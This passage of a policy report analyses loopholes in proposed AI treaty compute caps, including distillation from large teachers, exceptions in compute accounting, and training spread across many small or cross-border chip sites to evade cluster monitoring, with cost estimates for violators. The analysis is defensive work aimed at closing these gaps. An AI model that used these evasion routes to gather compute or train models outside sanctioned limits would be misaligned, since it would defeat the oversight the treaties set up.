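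Developers can make distillation harder. The agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million, which is still more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek's student needed. Such defences also can't protect a teacher whose parameters anyone can download.

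### Adding the teacher's compute to the student's

Causal-history accounting would remove the advantage by counting all the computation that influenced a model, including the training of base models and teachers. Aguirre defines it through a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation that could have changed the model if its result had been different. If some of the training data came from another AI, the graph includes that AI's training, and so on backwards. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe it had no influence. A student trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and distilled from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP therefore has a total of at least 1.009 × 10^26 FLOP.

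Aguirre ends the chain of inherited compute "where a human has provided a significant change to the input". Without some such exception, an essay by a person who had once consulted a chatbot would inherit the chatbot's training compute. But an edited text still depends on the model that drafted it. Suppose a company pays people to spend ten minutes rewriting each of a teacher model's 800,000 reasoning traces. That would take about 133,000 hours and cost about $3.3 million at $25 an hour. If the rewriting counts as significant, the teacher's training compute would not count toward the new model's total, even if it was 10^26 FLOP, which costs around $100 million. The exception would be safer if it covered only text that a person wrote independently, though inspectors would have trouble distinguishing such text from edited model output.

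Aguirre also leaves out trial models that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". A developer could train twenty models with 9 × 10^26 FLOP each and have a person keep the best. Together they would use 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, eighteen times Aguirre's cap, but the surviving model would count as 9 × 10^26 and be legal. Choosing one of twenty similar models adds little capability in itself, but the developer's engineers learn what works from the other nineteen. If software makes the choice, the exception no longer applies and the total is far over the cap, so legality depends on whether a person approved the top-ranked model. The exception does not cover a discarded model that generated training data for the chosen one, because that model was a teacher.

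Another version of causal-history accounting uses a cutoff date of September 2021. It adds up all the computation in a model's history back to before that date, including the computation behind base models, models that wrote training data, and whatever went into those models. It makes no exception for human editing. A developer can skip the accounting by starting from random parameters and using only data that provably existed before September 2021, in random order. The cutoff is over a year before the release of ChatGPT, and AI had written very little of the web by then.

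This safe harbour is fairly practical, at least under a low cap. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. MassiveText, a collection that DeepMind described in 2021, had about 2.3 trillion. A run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would need nearly 60 trillion, and the old web might not supply that much good text. A model trained only on old text would also lack information about later events and software.

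Even old text can carry a teacher's influence if a newer model selects it. In 2024 Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade a sample of web pages for educational value, trained a filter on the grades, and kept only the pages that passed. Models trained on those pages did noticeably better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although Llama 3 had written none of the text. Aguirre's rule covers this because it counts data preparation. The safe harbour needs an explicit ban on such filters.

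### Web text partly written by AI

Developers who want a model to have current knowledge have to train it on the current web, which contains a lot of AI-written text. When *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such answers in the final stage of pre-training.

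A strict causal count includes all of an earlier model's training compute, however little that model influenced the new one. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and one paragraph by GPT-4 in the training data would add all of it to the new model's count. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore outlaw every new model trained on recent web pages. A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves more room, but the developer would have to add up the training compute of every model whose writing might be in the data. Aguirre's exception for human changes would exclude some pages, but nobody can establish who edited what across billions of them.

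Counting a teacher's compute in proportion to the teacher's share of the student's training text would be manageable, but it would fail in the cases that matter most. The 1,000 traces used to train s1, for example, are a negligible share of the finished model's total training text, so this rule would count almost none of the teacher's compute.

A more workable rule would depend on what the developer knowingly did. A treaty could count all of a teacher's training compute if the developer generated, bought or deliberately collected the teacher's outputs, and ignore AI text that turns up in a general collection of web pages. This count is feasible because it relies on records of where each dataset came from. But the rule would also be easier to cheat, because an outsider could post a million teacher answers on a public website for the developer to find.

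### The distillation loophole in accounting rules

Regulators must also decide whether a teacher's compute counts toward reporting thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that would count only end-to-end training and exclude repeated computations and discarded branches. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, reply that such rules would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They want to count everything a developer spends on a project, including data preparation, discarded models and the training of a teacher.

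Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said cost less than $6 million to train. That figure leaves out the cost of the teacher, an internal reasoning model from the R1 series that predates the R1 DeepSeek later built on V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call the figure misleading because, in their view, it omits the true cost of data taken from American models.

Casper and colleagues would exempt models and datasets that a developer gets free from the open web, because records of how people made open models are poor and everybody has access to these models anyway. They suggest that the exemption should not cover anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and download it again.

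The exemption solves the problem of web text and is sensible in a reporting rule. In a ban, it would leave out the largest part of the compute total, because anyone could use a downloadable teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP without counting that training, even though being freely available doesn't make the teacher less capable.

A company that buys answers from someone else's model may not know how much compute went into them. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate, and they also recommend a separate threshold for money spent, because the company knows what it paid. Their wording suggests an estimate of the compute used to answer the queries, which is much less than the compute used to train the model. On that reading, a firm would count all of the teacher's training compute if it trained the teacher itself, but almost none if it distilled a rival's model.

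The European Union's AI Act counts part of the compute a model inherits from its teacher. The recital that counts fine-tuning also lists "synthetic data generation", which covers the operations a teacher uses to write training data. It does not mention the teacher's own training.

### An old teacher and a new student under the MIRI draft

Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement and now uses it to teach a student model in a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. No clause in the draft treaty articles by Scher and colleagues on definitions, training, chips and research adds the teacher's training compute to the student's.

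Under the draft's definitions, the teacher's training was a separate training run because it optimized a different AI's parameters. The post-training cap does not apply to the student, because the student did not exist before the agreement. Its first training fits the draft's description of pre-training, which expressly includes supervised learning. The student therefore falls under the higher cap of 10^24 and is legal if inspectors approve it. If the company instead trained the old model further, it could use only a tenth as much compute, 10^23.

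A state that objected would have one decent argument from the text, which is that if the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies probabilities for every token, its operations are arguably part of the "computational process" that sets the student's parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the teacher has about 900 billion parameters and the student about 87 billion, and the student trains on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Running the teacher over all of them takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the student's own training, and the total of 4 × 10^24 exceeds the cap. The company could avoid this by having the teacher write the data beforehand, as a separate job that trains nothing, or by using the teacher for only a small part of the data.

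Inspectors are a better safeguard. The run is above the monitored threshold, so it needs their approval, and the company must open its code and all its data to review. The draft lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the whitelist of permitted techniques could exclude distillation or allow it only from weak teachers. A teacher running alongside the student would be obvious from the training code. Text that a teacher generated earlier is harder to recognise, and the article does not specifically require the company to say where its data came from, although the Coalition Technical Body can request any further documents.

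The draft's restrictions on research add little protection against distillation. They cover training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but distillation has been a standard technique since 2015, and applying it in the usual way is hardly research.

The student could add risk even though the draft already lets people run the teacher. It has about a tenth of the teacher's parameters, so it could run on a cluster too small to be monitored. Distillation can also give others, including customers in states outside the agreement, the abilities of a model whose owner never released it. A more serious risk is that the student can be trained further with reinforcement learning, as in the game-playing experiment. The drafters judged old models safe to run, but that judgement does not cover what a student might become after further training.

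Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two changes to reporting thresholds. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. If a treaty made these rules into bans, the first would prohibit even a tiny student of any model above 10^24 FLOP, which would stop companies from making small, cheap versions of models that remain legal. The second would lower the cap for distilled models to 10^23 FLOP, the same as MIRI's cap for post-training.

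| Way of counting | Compute counted for the student | Result under a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft as written | 9 × 10^23 | Legal if inspectors approve |
| MIRI draft, with the teacher's inference | About 4 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| Aguirre's causal graph | About 10^26 | Illegal, but legal under Aguirre's own cap of 10^27 |
| Casper and colleagues, company's own teacher | About 10^26 | Illegal |
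| Casper and colleagues, free downloaded teacher | About 4 × 10^24, all of it computation the company ran itself | Illegal |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold reduction | 9 × 10^23 | Illegal, because the cap falls to 10^23 |

The MIRI draft could cover the tenfold reduction by adding a sentence to its definition of post-training, so that the term includes training a new model on outputs knowingly collected from a model that predates the agreement. That would prevent the training of the 9 × 10^23 FLOP student, but a company could still fine-tune an existing 32-billion-parameter model on a teacher's reasoning, as DeepSeek did. Within the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the company could train such a model on about 52 billion tokens without anyone's approval, at least three times the number estimated for DeepSeek's student.

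## Training across many small sites and the definition of a cluster

A developer can train one model on many small sets of chips that exchange results over the internet, rather than splitting the training into separate runs. The compute cap still applies, because the run takes at least as many operations as it would on one cluster. But inspectors expect to detect a large run by finding its large cluster, and a run distributed this way may not have one. The MIRI draft leaves sets of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it had to define when many small sets count as one large one.

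### Why large runs have needed closely linked chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide it among several, which pass intermediate results to each other at every step. They also train many copies of the model at once, a method called data parallelism. Each copy trains on a different part of the data, and after every step the copies exchange and average their adjustments so they all start the next step with the same parameters.

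A single training step for a model with 70 billion parameters produces about 140 gigabytes of adjustments, stored as 16-bit numbers. Sending them takes about three seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second and about three hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

The chips also have to wait for each other, so a failure in one can stop the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, conventional large runs therefore depend on fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

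Researchers have since weakened all of these requirements. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method from 2023, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps, and the copies then exchange only the net change in their parameters. A 2025 version sends the changes in portions while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, published in 2026, keeps a run going when some sites fail and can mix different kinds of chip.

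*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of these ideas over ordinary internet connections. Each site trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a similar project from 2024 with a much smaller model, was about 82%. Exchanging changes only once every 30 steps and compressing them more than 146-fold cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000, roughly the ratio between the speeds of a data-centre link and a home connection.

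The 94.5% figure shows that the chips spent little time waiting, but not that each operation improved the model as much as it would have in a data centre. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of such projects, notes that the Covenant report leaves that question open.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training distributed when one organisation coordinates a run over several distant sites, and decentralised when many independent parties contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates them.

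Large companies already practise distributed training, mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are now working on networks to join such sites across regions. Smaller customers can buy something similar. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Each of these sites is a large, visible facility, so splitting training between them does not hide it.

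Supporters of decentralised training have a political aim as well as a technical one, which is to create models that the public owns and no company controls. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run without permission. A blockchain kept track of the participants and paid them, and a validator program tested each contribution before adding it to the model. At least 70 participants took part during the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round.

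Even so, the run was centrally coordinated. The company Covenant AI led the project, the participants exchanged results through one commercial storage service, and the team changed the training schedule partway through. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, though several startups were aiming to build one. A government enforcing a treaty can order a central coordinator to stop a run, but in a network without a coordinator, the remaining members can reorganise and carry on after any of them leaves.

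A state or firm trying to escape monitoring would most likely use distributed training, with one organisation secretly controlling all the sites. It could borrow methods that decentralised projects have publicly developed for training over slow links and on unreliable machines.

### The largest runs so far

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and just under half the cap in the two treaty texts.

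| Model | Trained over | Training compute | Share of a 10^24 FLOP cap | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 6% | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One company's clusters | 8.4 × 10^23 | 84% | 65.6% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so Consilience scored no better than chance. Covenant-72B slightly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, although it did worse on some other tests. The comparison favors Covenant-72B, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the Covenant team had newer training data. Still, the result shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model.

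All three internet runs were above MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and a run about twice the size of Covenant-72B would exceed MIRI's cap. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is about two thousand times the compute used for Covenant-72B. OpenAI's distributed run for GPT-4.5 was larger than the run for GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it exceeded the treaty caps at least twentyfold.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

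Article II, paragraph 16 of the MIRI draft defines the covered chip clusters that parties must declare and open to monitoring. A set of AI chips, or several sets networked together, qualifies if it has more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to the chips, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of it.

Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the machines "are networked to perform workloads together". Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people with a few chips at home would not form a cluster by accident.

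The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as a cluster even if the links between them are slow. Reporting rules under US Executive Order 14110, by contrast, covered only clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had links faster than 300 gigabits per second. A company could have stayed outside those rules by using slower links.

Suppose a developer trains one model on fifty sites in different cities, each with 16 H100s and an ordinary internet connection. The links between sites may be too slow for the bandwidth test, but the sites still count as one cluster because they perform a workload together. The developer has assembled an undeclared cluster of 800 H100s. If the run passes 10^24 FLOP, it also breaks Article IV, which limits the whole computational process wherever the chips are. As this report has used the terms so far, this is a violation rather than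 a circumvention.

The definition has some loose ends:

- Two unrelated firms in one office building have ten H100s each. The chips are in the same place and exceed the limit together, although neither firm can use the other's. One of the draft's own examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building, with no mention of who owns them.
- Three hundred sites with 100-megabit connections have 30 gigabits per second between them. If "sum of bandwidth" includes ordinary internet access, they form a cluster even if they have never exchanged any data. The drafters can hardly have meant this, and an annex should say which links count.
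- Hundreds of thousands of volunteers each lend a graphics card to a joint project. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 at its peak. If such a network trained a model, and the cards counted as AI chips, the volunteers' homes would together contain one covered cluster, which their governments would have to move into declared facilities.

The last case is unlikely for large models, since a home graphics card has far too little memory to hold one. Covenant-72B required participants to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Those eight are rated at about 18 H100-equivalents, so the draft would have covered every participant separately. INTELLECT-1 used machines with eight H100s, which were too small for the draft to cover.

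A harder problem with the joint-work test is proving that sites are working together. An inspector can count chips and measure a cable, but a small site looks much the same whether it works alone or with fifty others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that, although the draft already prohibited hidden networks, an owner whose site was discovered could deny taking part in one.

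### Why 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues chose the size limit to fit the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that it achieves half of this in practice. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that speed they reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so an unmonitored owner can easily do small training runs. Reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP would take two years.

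A lower limit would be safer in theory but harder to enforce. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend.

Two years may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI, uses a simple formula for the longest training run worth starting:

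T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. If all three grow quickly, a developer does better to start later with better chips, better methods and more money. The current growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 give 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) years, or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes factors of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03 under the treaty, which give about two years. The treaty would therefore make long, slow runs worthwhile by slowing the progress that now makes them obsolete.

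A violator could also train across several sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if slow links between them did not reduce throughput.

### How much is lost to slow links

Rahman built a simulator to estimate those losses. It reduces the raw number of operations in two steps:

C_quality = C × η × χ

C is the number of operations the chips perform. The factor η, between 0 and 1, reflects the losses from training on separate sites. Copies trained separately on different data diverge, and the average of many copies is worse than a model trained entirely in one cluster. This is usually the biggest loss, while compression loses only about 1%. The factor χ reflects a poor choice of model size. A small site can hold only a small model, which eventually improves little with more data. C_quality is the compute that a well-planned run in a single cluster would need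 to produce an equally good model.

Rahman estimates that a violator who used only sites below the 16-H100 limit could reach 10^24 FLOP, after the η losses, with about $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10^25 would take $31 million, about twenty times as much, and reaching 10^26 would take $3.8 billion, over a hundred times as much again. The 10^26 run would also produce a model no better than one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. A violator could therefore use small sites to break the caps in the two treaty texts cheaply, but approaching Aguirre's cap this way would waste a lot of money and compute.

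These estimates extrapolate well beyond the evidence. The experiments behind the main efficiency factors used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, while Rahman's estimates cover models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Some assumptions also favour the violator, such as an unlimited supply of good training text. But Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had assumed, and Rahman later raised the assumed compression. The figure for 10^24 is the most reliable of the three because it is only about twice the compute of an actual training run.

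### The memory test

The first version of the MIRI draft limited a cluster only by its speed, but chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed. In the simplest form of low-communication training, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. A site with memory-rich chips could stay under the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, and so train a much larger model.

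In April 2026 MIRI announced that the definition would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Rahman estimates that this reduces the largest model that fits on an unmonitored site from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The violator must then either train a model that is too small for the available compute or divide one model among several sites, and either choice wastes compute. For a model of the same quality, the violator needs about five times as many sites. The cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises by roughly 50%, from $31 million to about $46 million. MIRI's April announcement described the cost as nearly doubling, but the 50% estimate comes from a later paper that explains its method.

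The memory test seems worth having, since few people outside data centres own that much accelerator memory. A typical server with eight H100s has half the permitted amount. But the test doesn't protect MIRI's own cap of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman's cheapest way of reaching that total already stays within the memory limit, so breaking the cap still costs about $1.6 million. The test helps against runs several times larger than 10^24 FLOP.

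### Breaking up and moving chips

Article V gives parties 120 days to bring their covered clusters into declared facilities. An owner might divide a cluster of 64 H100s among four branch offices in response. Paragraph 3 forbids this. Parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" so that a covered cluster no longer counts as covered. Under paragraph 2, owners of smaller sets of chips may not combine them into a covered cluster, use them for prohibited training, or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring.

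The ban on breaking up clusters is useful because it applies whether or not the separate sites train a model together. Inspectors who find the four offices need only show that the chips used to be together and that the owner separated them to escape the definition of a cluster.

The ban on breaking up clusters depends on the owner's purpose, and owners have ordinary reasons to move chips. A bankrupt company might sell its 64 H100s to four unrelated buyers, which should be legal. A sale to four shell companies should not be, so inspectors would need to know who controls the buyers. The ban also covers only clusters that exist once the agreement is in force. It would not apply to a developer who buys 16 chips at a time for separate sites, or to a state that scatters its chips before the agreement takes effect. Both could keep their chips until someone proved they were using them together.

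Negotiators could close most of this gap with a rule that counts all the chips one owner controls, wherever they are. A firm with fifty small sites would then have to declare them even if they had never exchanged any data. Paragraph 1 of the draft comes close to such a rule. It bars parties from spreading chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the Coalition Technical Body order further consolidation, though that power is easiest to use on sites that are already known.

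The limit can also change. Scher and colleagues suggest that a limit of 8 H100-equivalents may prove necessary. A violator would then need twice as many sites, and a single site would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but one standard eight-H100 server would still go unmonitored. The head of the Technical Body can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

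### Finding a hidden network

Looking for suspicious internet traffic is unlikely to reveal training across many small sites, because most traffic is encrypted and the low-communication methods need no more bandwidth than an ordinary household has. These methods also weaken Seferis and Fist's proposal to identify cloud jobs as parts of one run by the heavy traffic between them. Limiting everyone's internet speed would hinder a violator, but Rahman rejects this as an extreme burden on the public.

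Limits on bandwidth are more practical inside monitored data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes giving a group of chips fast internal links and an external connection just fast enough to carry users' text to and from the model. Compression makes this harder than it looked in 2024, because training now requires sending much less data between groups of chips, but very slow links are still an obstacle. In Rahman's simulations, cutting the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raised the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

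Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, since distributed training lets many data centres act as one. Rahman agrees, adding that at 10^25 FLOP, training over home-speed connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. This is mostly because it wastes computation, so a violator has to obtain more chips without anyone noticing. A registry could record every sale, and future chips could prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from known servers, though most chips already in use can't. For small sets of chips, the MIRI draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, not a registry, because few chips are expected to remain unaccounted for after the first inventory.

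The violator also needs people to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site, and any of them might talk. Rahman recommends rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Investigators can also trace the money, as they do with bank customers who split large payments into smaller ones. Once they suspect a site, they can ask for a challenge inspection at short notice, and evidence from one site may lead them to the others.

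All of these methods work better against bigger networks. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B would take $441 million of chips, and a developer who spends that much will leave invoices and leases behind and employ many people. Hardware worth $1.6 million fills only a few small sites, which a few loyal employees could look after. MIRI's announcement calls secrecy highly unlikely, partly because a network would need tens of thousands of sites, but Rahman's estimates for runs near the treaty caps involve far fewer. At any scale, states are harder to catch than companies because they can protect their staff and hide their purchases.

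### Whether decentralised training ends compute thresholds

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, argues that compute thresholds will not last. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies. If regulators raise it to exempt them, developers will by then have learned to build equally capable models with less compute. Decentralised training weakens thresholds further, because if data centres must identify only their largest customers, developers can avoid being identified by keeping their orders small. Almost every developer has a reason to improve the technique, from large companies short of electricity to Chinese ones short of chips. The essay predicts that attempts at control would drive AI development underground, much as the war on drugs did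 with drugs.

The essay said nobody knew whether one training run could span data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B has since shown that the first is possible and Decoupled DiLoCo the second, which supports sceptics of compute caps.

Kryś and colleagues reply that these methods change where computation happens but not how much of it a model needs. Whoever owns the most chips keeps the advantage, particularly since large companies can adopt any useful technique the volunteers invent. Controls on chip supply therefore keep their value. The sceptic's example also concerns a rule that applies to each data centre separately, whereas the MIRI draft treats sites that work together as one cluster.

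When the cap is high, cost and scale favour the regulator, since anyone is unlikely to reach 10^27 FLOP from small hidden sites. At 10^24 FLOP, the sceptic has the stronger argument about detection, but the violator would also gain less. Spending $1.6 million would produce a model with about 40% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and the MIRI draft already lets people run DeepSeek-V3. To gain much, the violator would need a far larger network, better algorithms than other developers had before the agreement, or a strong older model to use as a teacher.

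## Training across borders and the state responsible for it

A developer who spreads one run over several sites can put the sites in different countries, so no single government controls the whole run. Suppose a company registered in state A employs engineers in state B, who train one model on 2,000 H100s, half in state C and half in state D. A, B and C have joined the MIRI draft, but D has not. The run takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, split equally between C and D, and lasts just over nine days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

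The training run is split in two, and each half is below the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. But the cap applies to the whole run, which exceeds it, so one of the four states has to stop the run.

### Who must report, approve or stop the run

Article IV bars each party from conducting such runs and obliges it "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The draft doesn't define jurisdiction. Under general international law, a state can make laws for its registered companies wherever they operate, but it can't enforce those laws on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit on enforcement in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

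State A has the clearest duty. Its company conducts the run, so A must forbid the run and report any plan for it to the Coalition Technical Body. A can fine the company or prosecute its directors, but it can't switch off chips in C or D. If the company has little more than a registered address in A, the government may not know about the run.

State C can switch off half the chips, but its duty under Article IV depends on how the company obtained them. A subsidiary in C that runs the training is clearly an entity within C's jurisdiction. So is a local cloud provider, but it could argue that it only rents out hardware and that its customer conducts the run. C's duties concerning the hardware are firmer. A thousand H100s must be in a declared facility, where Article VII requires continuous on-site checks of what the chips are doing.

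Even a smaller run, below the cap but above the monitored threshold, would have trouble getting approval. The American and Chinese inspectors must be "physically present at the training facility", a requirement written for a single facility. D has no duty to admit them, so they could see only half of the run and would have good reason to refuse approval.

State B's position is the least certain. The engineers work for a foreign company, and the draft doesn't say whether an individual is an "entity". But Article IV, paragraph 2(g) requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, without mentioning jurisdiction. Once B learns of the run, it has to order the engineers to stop. Taken literally, the paragraph would also require B to halt the chips in D, which B has no power to do.

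State D owes the others nothing under the draft, because a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't agreed to it.

| State | Link to the run | Duty under the MIRI draft | What the state can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company's registration | Report and forbid the run | The company's management and money |
| B | The engineers | Report and halt the run after discovering it | The engineers' work |
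| C | Half the chips | Declare and monitor the chips; forbid the run if an entity in C conducts it | Half the computation |
| D | Half the chips | None | Half the computation |

States A, B and C could each say afterwards that they expected another state to report the run. Article V of the draft addresses this problem for chips that move between countries by requiring the sending and receiving states to coordinate with the Technical Body. A similar rule for training could require every party with a link to a cross-border run to report it. The only drawback would be some duplicate paperwork.

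Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how inspectors could tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They expect a provider or host government to notice a violation sooner than an international inspector would, so a failure to report may be a sign of complicity. C would therefore be wise to report the run even if it believes the duty is A's.

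### Helping with a run

The draft is stricter about research split between countries. Article VIII, paragraph 4 forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and lists forms of help including funding, hosting and providing chips. Scher and colleagues say they wanted each state to be responsible for its part of the work. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, which is almost the case above.

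But the ban covers only research, and training a large model by established methods is not research. The ban would apply if the engineers in B were developing a new way to train outside monitored facilities. Article IV does not similarly ban helping with a training run, so a bank in another member state could finance the run without clearly breaching anything.

Article I fills part of the gap by forbidding parties to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Article II presumes that unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. B and C would struggle to argue that the engineering and the chip rental were unrelated to such development. However, Article I covers only activities "described in this Agreement", and no other article describes assistance with training.

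Scher and colleagues consider Article I stronger than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-armed states promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire nuclear weapons. Parties to the MIRI draft must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence projects in non-party states. But the draft contains no equivalent explicit promise not to assist such projects. If the United States imposed sanctions on D, C could not obstruct them, but the draft doesn't expressly forbid C's companies from helping D with training.

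The general law of state responsibility adds little here. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The International Court of Justice accepted this as customary law in 2007. If A's army conducted the training run and C's government knowingly lent it the chips, C would be responsible for its help as well as for any breach of its own duties.

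In the example, though, a private company conducts the run. Unless A directs or controls the company, its conduct doesn't count as A's, and C is helping a company rather than a state. The rule also fails in cases involving D, because the cap doesn't bind D. If D trained the model itself, it would not breach the treaty, so C would not be aiding a wrongful act. If D instead helped A's army train the model, D would not be responsible under the rule.

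Negotiators could extend the ban in Article VIII to training runs above the cap. They should also apply it expressly to companies, since paragraph 4 is addressed only to the parties. The ban would need to be limited to those who know, or have good reason to suspect, what they are helping with. Otherwise, a cloud provider would be liable even when a customer had lied to it.

### States outside the agreement

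The MIRI draft is meant to keep AI hardware away from states like D. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, and a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties. Selling even ordinary advanced chips to a non-party requires authorisation. Article XV gives a state leaving the agreement twelve months to surrender or disable its large clusters.

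These rules work slowly against a state that already has chips. AI chips typically last only a few years, so D's thousand H100s will eventually wear out, but the training run in the example takes nine days. D could also make its own chips.

Non-parties could still rent chips inside member states. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, and they mention that parties could, if necessary, ban renting chips to non-parties and giving them access to AI models. Banning model access would also make distillation harder, but banning rentals would push non-parties towards unmonitored chips.

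The drafters' commentary on rental considers customers from non-parties who use chips in member states. The example includes the more dangerous arrangement, in which a company from a member state uses chips in a non-party. Inspectors do not see those chips, and the main safeguard is the member state's control over its own company.

If that fails, Article XII allows sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against D. The parties would agree not to treat such action as aggression, but D would not have agreed to this. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and D could reasonably object that training a model is not one.

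### Enforcement in the other two proposals

The Miotti–Wasil draft makes each state responsible for regulating developers under its jurisdiction and enforcing the rules, but it doesn't say which state has jurisdiction over a training run that crosses borders. It commits the parties to negotiate the creation of an international agency later. It has no rule against selling chips to non-parties.

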